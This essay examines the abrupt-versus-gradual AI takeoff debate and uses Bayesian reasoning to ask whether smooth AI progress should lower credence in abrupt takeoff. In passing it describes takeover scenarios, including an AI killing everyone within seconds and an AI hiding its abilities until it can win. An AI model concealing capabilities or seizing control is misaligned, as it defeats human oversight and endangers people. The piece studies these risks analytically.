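# Would early AI jumps have counted as evidence for abrupt takeoff? A symmetry test for belief updates

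## The dispute over abrupt takeoff and the charge of one-sided counting

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability or below to AI far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long this transition will take and how much AI will have changed the world before it starts. Abrupt takeoff, also called fast takeoff, hard takeoff or "foom", is the view that the transition will be short and sudden, with little large-scale effect on the world beforehand. Gradual takeoff, often called slow or soft takeoff, is the view that AI will transform the world in continuous steps before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

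Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known defender of the abrupt view, illustrated it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online conversation. In his scenario, the world economy grows at about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds and turns the planet to its own purposes. The company that built the AI could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but regulators would have needed a few more years to approve it. Anyone who followed only the economic statistics would have had no warning.

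Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, described a more gradual takeoff in the same conversation. Programmers get poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and the assistants speed up programming a great deal well before any AI could overpower humanity. The same happens in other industries, and investment climbs into the trillions of dollars. At some point AI doubles the pace of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three months.

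A gradual takeoff could still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, which discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where height changes little from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still very steep. Davidson's model puts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. "Slow" is a poor label for that, and *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. The "even faster" in the title reflects Christiano's point that the world changes sooner if weak systems speed things up before strong ones exist. Yudkowsky called that framing disingenuous because gradualists usually expect AI's large effects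 to come later, counting from today.

The disagreement affects what people should do now. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if takeoff is gradual, researchers can test their safety methods on AI slightly below human level, and governments will see the danger coming. If it is abrupt, researchers must prepare the methods without trial and error on such systems, and the methods have to work the first time.

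### Two disputes under one name

People often treat two separate arguments about abrupt takeoff as one. The older began in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project with a simple general method could pull far ahead of everyone else. He expected a local leap in ability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", driven mostly by better algorithms. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes his rough guess that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough to run a mind about as smart as a person's. Hanson expected AI developers to share and trade their improvements, so that the whole economy would speed up together. He thought machine ability would come mainly from vast stores of knowledge and computing power. Both men expected an economy of machine minds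 to grow very fast by present standards, but they disagreed about whether the growth would be concentrated in one place.

A decade later, Christiano (2018) defended the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody usually builds it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, with growth and military power almost as great. The world should therefore already look very different by the time the incredibly intelligent version arrives. This argument does not depend on Hanson's doubts about general methods, because Christiano could grant that one simple method will do nearly everything and still hold that its usefulness will rise in small steps.

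Yudkowsky disputed the middle step of this argument, replying that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have 10 per cent of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before it. He added that even steady technical progress might not show in the world, because regulators hold back useful products and an AI that is not yet strong enough to win has every reason to hide its abilities.

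Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused capacity. AI developers do select for usefulness, he argued, and competition should leave few such capacities unused. Yudkowsky still held that the human case proves a small design change can produce a huge range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

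*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from 2020, sorts historical precedents by how suddenly they arrived and why. Guns improved continuously from weapons worse than the crossbow. Powered flight came suddenly, partly because very few people were working on it and partly because there is little middle ground between not flying and flying. Nuclear weapons came suddenly for a physical reason, since a chain reaction either sustains itself or does not. If AI is valuable enough to attract heavy investment, neglect cannot produce a sudden leap, and the abrupt view then depends on AI having a threshold like the one for nuclear weapons. The essay also notes that both camps accept that progress will be very quick once AI matches humans across the board, but disagree about the period before that.

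The Hanson and Christiano disputes are about different questions, so a single observation can favour Yudkowsky in one and count against him in the other. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, only to predict the next word of a text, but it could also translate, answer questions and write passable prose. That breadth from a single method seems to favour Yudkowsky over Hanson. But the same model favours Christiano over Yudkowsky if models of this family also improve steadily as developers make them larger, and if the early ones are nearly worthless commercially, which is how Christiano described Codex, GPT-3's program-writing descendant.

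Comparing his views with Hanson's, Yudkowsky told Christiano that 2015 to 2020 had gone to "a much more Eliezerish side than Eliezer on the Eliezer-Hanson axis", and he counted it as his own error that he had not been extreme enough. Christiano said in the same conversation that, so far as Yudkowsky's views predicted anything about those years, the predictions had been much more wrong than right. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disagrees with Yudkowsky even on the comparison with Hanson, and gives Hanson a slight edge overall, chiefly for having stressed computing power and shared methods.

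### Christiano's measure of gradual takeoff

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano proposed a measure based on world output, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide in a year. Takeoff is gradual if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If *Y*(*t*) is output at time *t* and *T* is the start of the first year over which output doubles, the condition is that *Y*(*t* + 4) ≥ 2*Y*(*t*) for some *t* no later than *T* − 4. The four-year interval must be complete before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise any one-year doubling would pass the test, because in a growing economy output also doubles over every four-year interval that contains that year.

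A doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long past doublings took: 1,000 years for the one ending around the year 1000, then 600, 200 and 100 years, two of 40 years each, and then 20. The fastest on the list took 15 years and ended in 1975. So on this measure, even the gradual view predicts growth several times faster than any on record.

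Growth also rarely skips the intermediate pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for periods in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The three centuries after 1300 come close, but he ruled them out because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. He described the episode as a brief acceleration.

Yudkowsky was willing to be judged by this measure if an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling. In that case, he would argue that no four-year doubling will come before it. But he did not think the measure captured his view, because he thinks world output tends to follow its existing trend until something overwhelms it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives abrupt takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

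*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and an ordinary part, and notes that the AI-driven part can grow smoothly for years while it is too small to affect total output. Whether the takeoff counts as gradual or abrupt can then depend on how fast that part grows. If the ordinary part grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI-driven part, starting from almost nothing, triples every year, total output slightly more than doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as gradual. If the AI-driven part instead grows tenfold every year, just as smoothly, total output rises by only about a quarter in the corresponding four years, and the takeoff counts as abrupt. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more broadly that economic output is overrated as a measure of AI timelines and takeoff speeds.

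Results on this measure also come very late. Christiano noticed this when he tried to turn the disagreement into a bet on whether world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, but he himself could not collect until the world ended. Anyone who wants earlier evidence has to look at smaller events. The obvious candidates are capability jumps, which are gains well above the earlier trend on some stated measure but far short of takeoff itself.

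### The charge and the main reply

Yudkowsky did use such events as evidence. In the 2021 conversation he said that the sort of person who accepts arguments like Hanson's "gets caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are both DeepMind systems; the first beat the best human Go players, and the second predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano objected that nobody can be caught out by events unless the rival view had predicted something different, and he could not tell what Yudkowsky's view ruled out. To him it seemed to predict "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand".

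The charge of one-sided counting turns that complaint into an argument about the years that followed, on the assumption that they were smooth:

1. If AI ability had jumped between 2019 and 2024, people who expect abrupt takeoff would have cited the jumps as confirmation.
2. The jumps did not come.
3. If seeing something would rightly raise a person's credence in a view (the probability that the person gives to it), then looking and not seeing it must lower that credence.
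4. So credence in abrupt takeoff should be lower than it was in 2019.

Premise 1 is historical, and the evidence for it is what particular people wrote in their forecasts and in their reactions to events such as AlphaGo. It needs care because people sometimes cite as confirmation things that confirm nothing. If believers in abrupt takeoff would have been wrong to cite the jumps, they are guilty of a bad habit, but the absence of jumps gives them no reason to change their minds. Premise 2 is empirical and depends on which measure of AI ability one chooses and which trend one projects forward. Premise 3 is mathematical and follows from the rules of probability, so no discovery about AI could overturn it. The conclusion gives only the direction of the change in belief, so a fall from 60 per cent to either 59 or 10 would satisfy it.

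Defenders of the abrupt view mostly reply that their theory covers only what happens past a certain threshold. Yudkowsky compared the situation to a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons about 22,000-fold, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold. An engineer who watched the factor rise smoothly from 0.9 to 0.99 would have learned nothing from that smoothness about what happens above 1. Similarly, on this reply, the theory doesn't predict whether progress will be smooth or jumpy in the years before AI can sustain its own improvement. Yudkowsky said in the conversation that his more confident claims concern AI after it has risen out of "the metaphorical atmosphere" and the turbulence has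 died down.

Christiano was willing to accept a disagreement with no observable consequences before the end, provided that Yudkowsky stopped claiming credit for events that had already happened.

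## What conservation of expected evidence requires

The rule of probability behind the charge of one-sided counting has a short proof. Let *H* be a hypothesis, such as abrupt takeoff, and let *E* be an observation, such as a capability jump in the coming year. P(*H*) is a person's present credence in *H*, and P(*H* | *E*) is the credence they should have after learning that *E* happened. Since *E* either happens or does not, the probability of *H* splits into two parts:

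P(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not-*E*)

The probability that *H* and *E* are both true is the probability of *E* multiplied by the probability of *H* given *E*. The same holds for not-*E*, so:

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not-*E*) P(not-*E*)

The right-hand side is an average of the two credences the person might end up with, weighted by how likely each result is. An average lies between the things averaged. So if *E* would raise the credence, not-*E* must lower it, unless the person was already certain which result would come. Rearranging the identity gives the size of the fall:

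P(*H*) − P(*H* | not-*E*) = [P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H*)] × P(*E*) / P(not-*E*)

Yudkowsky named the rule "conservation of expected evidence" in an August 2007 essay. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the rule's older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. *[SEQ RERUN] Conservation of Expected Evidence* says in a summary of the essay that people can set out to test a theory but not to confirm it. Anyone who expects an observation to raise their credence on average should already have raised it.

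Yudkowsky's best-known example appears in the companion essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, which quotes it from a book by Robyn Dawes. In February 1942, the California politician Earl Warren was testifying at a congressional hearing in San Francisco when a questioner pointed out that Japanese-Americans had so far committed no sabotage or espionage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him that a fifth column, a hidden group working for the enemy, was saving its sabotage for a strike timed like Pearl Harbor. Yudkowsky granted that a fifth column might delay, but sabotage is even less likely if no fifth column exists. The months without sabotage therefore had to lower the probability that one existed.

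One commenter defended Warren by separating three possibilities: no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs, and a disciplined organisation that chooses its moment. The lack of sabotage does favour the disciplined organisation over scattered saboteurs, and Warren's words were partly about timing. But it can't favour the disciplined organisation over no saboteurs, because everyone would see the same quiet in either case. The defence works only for someone who already had strong independent reasons to believe that saboteurs existed, and those reasons, rather than the quiet, justify that belief. Likewise, a believer in abrupt takeoff who reads smooth progress as the prelude to a jump needs strong independent reasons to expect the jump.

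### One jump, one quiet year, five quiet years

As an illustration, suppose a person gives abrupt and gradual takeoff a credence of 50 per cent each. They think a capability jump in the coming year has a 40 per cent chance of happening if takeoff will be abrupt and a 20 per cent chance if it will be gradual. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 500 of each kind, a jump would happen in 200 of the abrupt worlds and 100 of the gradual ones. If the person sees a jump, they are in one of those 300 worlds, 200 of which are abrupt, so their credence in abrupt takeoff rises to 66.7 per cent. If they see no jump, they are in one of the other 700 worlds, 300 of which are abrupt, so their credence falls to 42.9 per cent.

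The person expects a jump with probability 0.3 and a quiet year with probability 0.7. The weighted average of the two possible credences is 0.3 × 66.7 + 0.7 × 42.9, which is 50 per cent, the same as their starting credence.

The rise is 16.7 points and the fall only 7.1, because the rule requires the less likely result to move the credence further. The imbalance grows as jumps become rarer. If a jump had a probability of 0.1 on the abrupt view and 0.02 on the gradual view, seeing one would raise the credence from 50 to 83.3 per cent, while a quiet year would lower it only to 47.9. Someone who holds this version of the abrupt view can fairly treat a jump as strong evidence and a quiet year as very weak evidence, but they cannot ignore the quiet year entirely. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people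 overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so they may find it hard to weigh the two results correctly in practice.

Small falls in credence add up, and they are easiest to track using odds, the credence in a view divided by the credence in its rival. Each observation multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation on the first view divided by its probability on the rival view. In the main example, a quiet year has a probability of 0.6 on the abrupt view and 0.8 on the gradual view, so it multiplies the odds of abrupt takeoff by 0.75. Five quiet years reduce even odds to 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, which is a credence in abrupt takeoff of about 19 per cent.

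That calculation assumes that, on either view, the years are independent, so a quiet year doesn't change the chance of a jump in the next. The assumption is doubtful because "abrupt takeoff" covers several theories, and a person may be unsure which is right. Suppose half of their credence in the abrupt view belongs to a version on which each year has a 0.6 chance of a jump, and half to a version on which the chance is 0.2, the same as on the gradual view. The average is still 0.4, so the first quiet year has the same effect as before. But it also shifts credence from the 0.6 version to the 0.2 version, which makes later quiet years weaker evidence against the abrupt view.

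| Quiet years so far | Credence in abrupt takeoff if years are independent | Credence if the abrupt view has a jumpy and a quiet version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 29.7% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 19.2% | 34.0% |

In the right-hand column the credence can never fall below a third, however long the quiet lasts, because quiet years are equally likely under the quiet version and the gradual view. The quiet version rises from 25 to 33 per cent. A believer could therefore truthfully say that smooth progress has made them more confident in an abrupt takeoff that comes without warning, but they would have to admit that it has made them less confident in abrupt takeoff overall.

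The yearly results could depend on one another in other ways too. If a single cause determined all five, such as a research method that happened to improve smoothly, the five quiet years would count as one observation and the credence would stop at 42.9 per cent. If the abrupt view instead implied that a jump becomes more likely with each year that passes without one, each quiet year would be stronger evidence against that view than the last. In every case, the correct update depends on how probable this year's result was on each view, given the results of earlier years.

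### Conditions for a fair test

The identity is always true, but people can misapply it, most easily by changing the hypothesis between one result and the next. Someone who expects abrupt takeoff might count a jump as evidence for the broad claim that AI ability can leap, then respond to years without jumps by saying that the theory covers only AI past a threshold. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, complained that people who expect disaster sometimes want to "have things both ways" like this, making no confident predictions about the time before the disaster except the ones they later claim credit for.

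People can also switch hypotheses without noticing. "Takeoff will be abrupt" and "an abrupt takeoff will happen by 2040" sound alike, but the second also depends on when powerful AI arrives. Suppose rapid progress raises someone's probability of powerful AI by 2040 from 50 to 90 per cent, while the smoothness of that progress lowers their probability that the takeoff would then be abrupt from 50 to 40 per cent. Their probability of an abrupt takeoff by 2040 rises from 25 to 36 per cent, so they could honestly report growing more worried about abrupt takeoff even though the evidence has made them think abruptness less likely.

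The person also has to decide what counts as a jump before looking at the results. Suppose researchers track 20 separate measures of AI ability, and on either view each has a 5 per cent chance of jumping in a given year. The chance that at least one of them jumps is 64 per cent. Someone who chooses the measure afterwards can usually find one that jumped if they want a jump, and can almost always find one that didn't if they don't. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a response to Carlsmith's essay, is a small-scale example of the better practice. It records predictions for the next year or so, along with how to update if they turn out wrong.

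Every result therefore has to count, including a year without a jump. In the main example, a person who doubles their odds after each jump but ignores quiet years will move from 50 to 55 per cent on average in one year. They could predict this rise before seeing any evidence. Doubling the odds after a jump is correct, so no single update looks biased. The bias comes entirely from not updating in quiet years, when nothing prompts them to think about the question.

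Finally, the hypothesis must give the observation a different probability than its rival does. If the probabilities are the same, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither a jump nor a quiet year can change the odds. Yudkowsky came close to holding a hypothesis with this problem in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a transcript of his conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo asked whether, around 2008 to 2015, he had made any predictions about what AI would be able to do before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human thought. Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind", and added that his model did not lead him to expect to know such things except in rare flashes.

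But a view can lose credence even if its holders decline to predict. Suppose gradualists give a quiet year a probability of 0.8, and a believer in abrupt takeoff, professing ignorance, gives it 0.5. After a quiet year, someone who started with equal credence in the two views should lower their credence in the abrupt view to 38 per cent, because the gradualists gave that outcome a higher probability. The quiet year would leave credences unchanged only if the believer had also given it 0.8, and a believer who always matched the gradualists in this way would expect the same things as they do until the threshold. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this point in the same conversation. He called GPT-3's abilities "some evidence" for the view of Dario Amodei, who had worked on the model at OpenAI, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. He thought Amodei's view was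 close to Christiano's.

The test also needs a clearly defined observation. "No jumps before takeoff" and "no takeoff yet" are different observations, but they are easy to confuse because both describe the same uneventful years. The absence of jumps is evidence about what the approach to takeoff looks like, while the absence of takeoff is mainly evidence about timing and favours the gradual view only if the abrupt view made an early takeoff more likely. If someone had even credence in the two views and gave takeoff by 2024 a probability of 0.2 on the abrupt view and 0.1 on the gradual one, seeing no takeoff by then would lower their credence in the abrupt view from 50 to 47 per cent. If they gave it the same probability on both views, their credence would not change.

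Carlsmith compares this second kind of evidence to what an atheist scientist gets each moment that God fails to appear in a tower of flames. Each such moment should make her more confident in her atheism, but only very slightly, because she never expected the flames. He sets aside a complication about observers. In a scenario like Yudkowsky's, where takeoff kills everyone within seconds, nobody would be left to record it, so people who are alive to ask the question will always find that such a takeoff has not yet happened. Ordinary capability jumps are better evidence because they leave plenty of witnesses.

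### Updates in a foreseeable direction

Carlsmith shows that people can sometimes predict which way their own minds will change without breaking the rule, although many take the rule to forbid this. The average change they expect, counting both rises and falls, has to be zero. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result, should expect with 99 per cent confidence to become more sure. The 1 per cent chance of a fall to zero balances the 99 per cent chance of a one-point rise. Similarly, a person who thinks jumps are unlikely on either view should expect their credence in abrupt takeoff to fall slightly in most years.

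Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about predictable updates in his conversation with Ngo. He said he had often learned a specific fact about one subject, changed his mind about another, and then realised that any specific fact would have pushed him the same way. His example was estimating how much computing power an AGI would need by comparison with the human brain. He thought that learning anything definite about how the first AGI used computation would make the comparison look worse, because brains and computers work so differently that the amounts of computation they use are barely connected.

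Ngo replied with a case in which learning the specifics had moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. He had once found it fairly persuasive that humans had "foomed" by the standards of evolution, so AI would too. After studying the change from chimpanzees to humans more closely, he decided that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of it, and that nothing like this shift would occur when developers train AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI has other advantages, because developers can run more and more of it, while human brains can't be enlarged or joined together. Ngo said he also believed this argument less after looking into the details, because developers at the time had difficulty using more computing power on a network they had already trained.

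Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, told Yudkowsky that Ngo seemed to be asking him to "either back down from, or clarify" the claim. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to make the general argument for exactly what Ngo cared about, partly because he did not understand Ngo's model. He had raised the idea to get around a dilemma: if his theory of how to build AGI was true, publishing it would harm the world, and if it was false, no argument based on it would be sound.

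Yudkowsky's claim is consistent with the rule, which applies to people's expectations about their own credence. People can consistently expect someone else's credence to drift. In the jump example, a convinced gradualist, who puts the chance of a jump at 0.2, expects the person at 50 per cent to be at 47.6 per cent on average a year later. A convinced believer in abrupt takeoff, who puts the chance at 0.4, expects that person to be at 52.4 per cent on average. Each expects the evidence to move the undecided person towards their own view. The undecided person averages the two forecasts and so expects to be at 50 per cent on average.

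Yudkowsky could therefore sincerely predict that Ngo would come to agree with him, but Ngo had no reason to change his view because of that prediction until he had some independent reason to trust it. Learning the specifics is a test only if it can produce results like Ngo's counterexample.

Carlsmith was worried about people who could foresee their own updates but failed to make them. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and he more than doubled that figure soon afterwards. Conservation of expected evidence implies that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their credence will ever grow *x*-fold, because otherwise the average of their future credences would exceed their present one. In 2021, Carlsmith should therefore have given at most a 50 per cent chance to his credence ever reaching 10 per cent.

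The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain, because when their credence falls, their credence in the opposite grows. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of abrupt takeoff in 2019 gave everything else 10 per cent. That 10 per cent would have to grow fivefold for their credence in abrupt takeoff to drop to 50 per cent, so they should have put the chance of such a drop at no more than 20 per cent. If they thought five smooth years quite likely, and would have dropped to 50 per cent after seeing them, they were overconfident from the start.

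One of Carlsmith's examples, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, shows how someone can expect their estimate of a danger to rise. A traveller going down a river by boat is 80 per cent sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill. The risk of death is now 8 per cent, and the traveller should be 80 per cent confident that it will soon rise to 10 per cent. But they should not expect it to rise to 50 per cent, and if it does, they must have seen something besides the missing sign.

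This example works only if the traveller can't tell from the sound upstream how big the waterfall is. Carlsmith grants that some dangers may be like that, showing no sign until shortly before they arrive, but he thinks people should expect some clues and look for them.

A person need not adopt every credence they foresee having. Carlsmith mentions someone with a fear of flying who knows that a crash will feel more likely once they are on board, but this gives them no reason to worry more today. One version of the Reflection Principle says that people should now believe what they expect their better-informed future selves to believe. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, amends it for cases in which the future self has lost information. People also should not keep an old estimate just to look consistent. If the earlier estimate was bad, Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and moving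 straight to the better one.

### Checking a record of changing forecasts

If a forecaster has reported credences over several years, an outsider can check them for some kinds of error without knowing what the right credences were. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test based on two quantities, where π is the credence at a given time. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in π from each report to the next. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is largest at 50 per cent and zero at certainty. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so a person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain.

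The proof uses the same rule as before. If the credence goes from π to π′ in one step, a little algebra shows that

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

Conservation of expected evidence means that the average of π′ is π, so the right-hand side averages to zero. If movement is too large over many steps, the forecaster's probabilities tend to drift back towards 50 per cent, which can happen when they overreact to news or forget earlier evidence. If movement is too small, they may be underreacting, or reading new evidence as support for what they already believe.

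Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters who made 593,218 probability estimates about 291 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. Their estimates moved about 20 per cent more than their growing certainty justified. Forecasters whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half.

Their illustration of a politician who must avoid gaffes resembles the case of the quiet years. Suppose he wins only if he makes no gaffes in the last three days of a campaign, and each day he has an even chance of making one. An observer initially gives him a 12.5 per cent chance of winning. This rises to 25, 50 and then 100 per cent after each day without a gaffe, but falls to zero if he makes one. A run of updates in one direction is therefore not in itself a sign of bias. Someone whose credence in abrupt takeoff fell every year from 2019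 to 2024 may have reasoned perfectly, provided that a jump would have raised it by the right amount.

For the same reason, the test is poor at detecting the alleged one-sided counting. At 50 per cent the factor (2π − 1) is zero, so any update passes. A person who would go from 50 to 70 per cent after either a jump or a quiet year therefore passes at the first step. Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one answer, and that no single record can fail their test for having moved too little.

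Running the test on takeoff forecasts would require dated probabilities for one fixed claim, such as whether Christiano's four-year doubling will come first. A series of best guesses about the year AGI will arrive is not enough, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any such series could come from correct updating unless the forecaster also reports how uncertain each guess is. The probabilities would also have to change enough, and Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is a total movement of at least 3 across all the forecasts. The fall from 50 to 19 per cent over five independent quiet years has a movement of only about 0.02, so reaching 3 would take about 155 forecasters with that record.

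Even that many forecasters would not be enough, because they would all have watched the same five years. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal only on average, across histories with jumps and histories without them. In the quiet-year example, uncertainty falls by 0.095, nearly five times the movement, although every update is correct. A useful version of the test would therefore need each forecaster to give probabilities on many separate questions, such as whether particular measures of AI ability will jump by particular dates, so that the answer is yes for some and no for others.

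## What writers before 2020 said they expected to see before takeoff

The main writings about takeoff from before 2020 are essays, online debates and one well-known book. In them, writers mostly argued about what AI could eventually do and seldom gave probabilities for dated events. To estimate how likely a capability jump between 2019 and 2024 was under the abrupt view, a reader has to infer it from passages about something else. Some writers said outright what they expected AI to look like before takeoff. Others made statements that imply an expectation only with an added assumption, and some gave no expectation.

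A view without forecasts may still give an observation a different probability than its rival does. Its defenders may never have worked out what it implies, so the details of what they wrote matter.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two scales of intelligence. In everyday life, the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's own scale, where distance represents difference in brain design, starts with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, the last two side by side, and extends far beyond Einstein to the right. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by at most some minor genetic differences. A chimpanzee is much further from either of them.

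Yudkowsky wanted readers to stop treating human genius as the top of the intelligence scale. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw his drawing of the scale at a 2006 conference and told him that Einstein belonged far off to the right. The rest of Yudkowsky's essay is about taking an imagined superintelligence as a role model instead of Einstein. The essay doesn't discuss how long AI would spend at any point on the scale.

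Readers nonetheless took Yudkowsky's intelligence scale, which places the village idiot close to Einstein, as a prediction about the pace of AI progress. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) presents the scale as his forecast of how AI progress will look. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that people sometimes infer from the short distance between the two men that little development effort separates them, and so that AI will progress very quickly around human level. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* spells out and rejects this inference, which implies that AI would never spend years "employable but cognitively limited".

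The timetable assumes that developers cover distance in brain design at a steady pace. If they need ten years to get from a chimpanzee's level to the village idiot's, and the gap from there to Einstein is a twentieth as wide, they would reach Einstein six months later. But two machines can be nearly identical in design and still be far apart in development. A car with a blocked fuel line is nearly identical to a working car, but developers don't perfect the blocked version before building one that works. AI Impacts also argues that the human range is wide compared with the space below it, because on most tasks some people perform at the very bottom.

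Even if AI improves at a steady pace, whether a jump appears depends on the measure. Progress in design would look smooth, while a ranking of AI against people would put AI at the bottom for years and then ahead of everyone within months. Someone who believed in the scale could therefore expect both a smooth line in design and a leap in the ranking, but neither expectation would apply until AI had reached the human range. Yudkowsky later conceded, because of how long AI took to cross the human range at Go, that the range was a little broader than he had thought. He too seems to have read the scale as implying something about how long the crossing would take.

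### Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate

In his debate with Hanson later that year, Yudkowsky predicted that a leap over "weeks or hours" would come "at some point", which leaves open what would happen in the years before it. He was more definite in his comments under Hanson's posts, which appear alongside the essays in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

On 10 December, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's scenario as a single AI growing in roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant more than twenty tenfold increases in ability. Yudkowsky replied that so much growth in a week did not sound right, except at the tail end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected developers to need "some number of years" to push the AI to a critical point, after which it would make two to six tenfold improvements before reaching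 nanotechnology. The next day he added that even a two-year takeoff would be enough for his argument.

Yudkowsky expected years of development before the threshold, but he did not say whether ability would rise smoothly or in jumps. He also thought much of this development could happen out of public view. When Hanson suggested that the world might notice a two-year takeoff after one year and destroy the AI, Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". If developers can hide a takeoff, they can also hide a jump, so a lack of public jumps is weaker evidence of what their systems can do.

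Yudkowsky made his fullest case for abrupt takeoff in *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from 2 December 2008. Its main argument is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites the methods by which it thinks. He wrote that evolution improved the brains of human ancestors at a roughly linear or accelerating rate, and that human brains have since expanded knowledge at a roughly exponential rate. In each case, the thing doing the improving stayed about the same. But an AI that improves itself also gets better at improving itself, and he expected this loop either to die out quickly or to explode. He thought a moderate pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

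Readers disputed the keyhole argument in the comments. Yudkowsky had illustrated the loop with the equation for compound interest, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where *y* is the thing that grows and *m* sets the rate. Its solution is *y* = e^(*mt*). One commenter pointed out that the equation contains no keyhole, because *m* can take any value and growth can therefore be slow, fast or anything in between. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call a six-month takeoff unlikely while admitting that nobody could calculate the trajectory. He answered that people can estimate how small a region of space an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth, even if they cannot predict its path. He concluded that, from a human point of view, a self-improving AI will either be so slow that it is stuck or so fast that it explodes.

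People could test this conclusion before takeoff. If AI sped up AI research by 50% and the speedup stayed near that level for several years, that would be the moderate pace that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. Christiano's gradual takeoff includes such a period. The time AI spends as a useful but limited research assistant is therefore a better test of the argument from self-improvement than jumps in test scores are. A defender could still reply that the self-improvement loop has not closed while people do most of the work. One of the commenters had already noted that people would do all of it at first, possibly for many years.

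Yudkowsky set a limit on how late the explosion could come. He placed the critical threshold at, or probably well before, the point where an AI can write its own textbooks of AI theory, which requires working out new theory and not just compiling what people already know. If an AI could do this and still had not taken off, that would count heavily against his view. But the threshold could be almost anywhere below that point, so defenders of his view can explain a year without an explosion by saying that AI has not reached the threshold yet.

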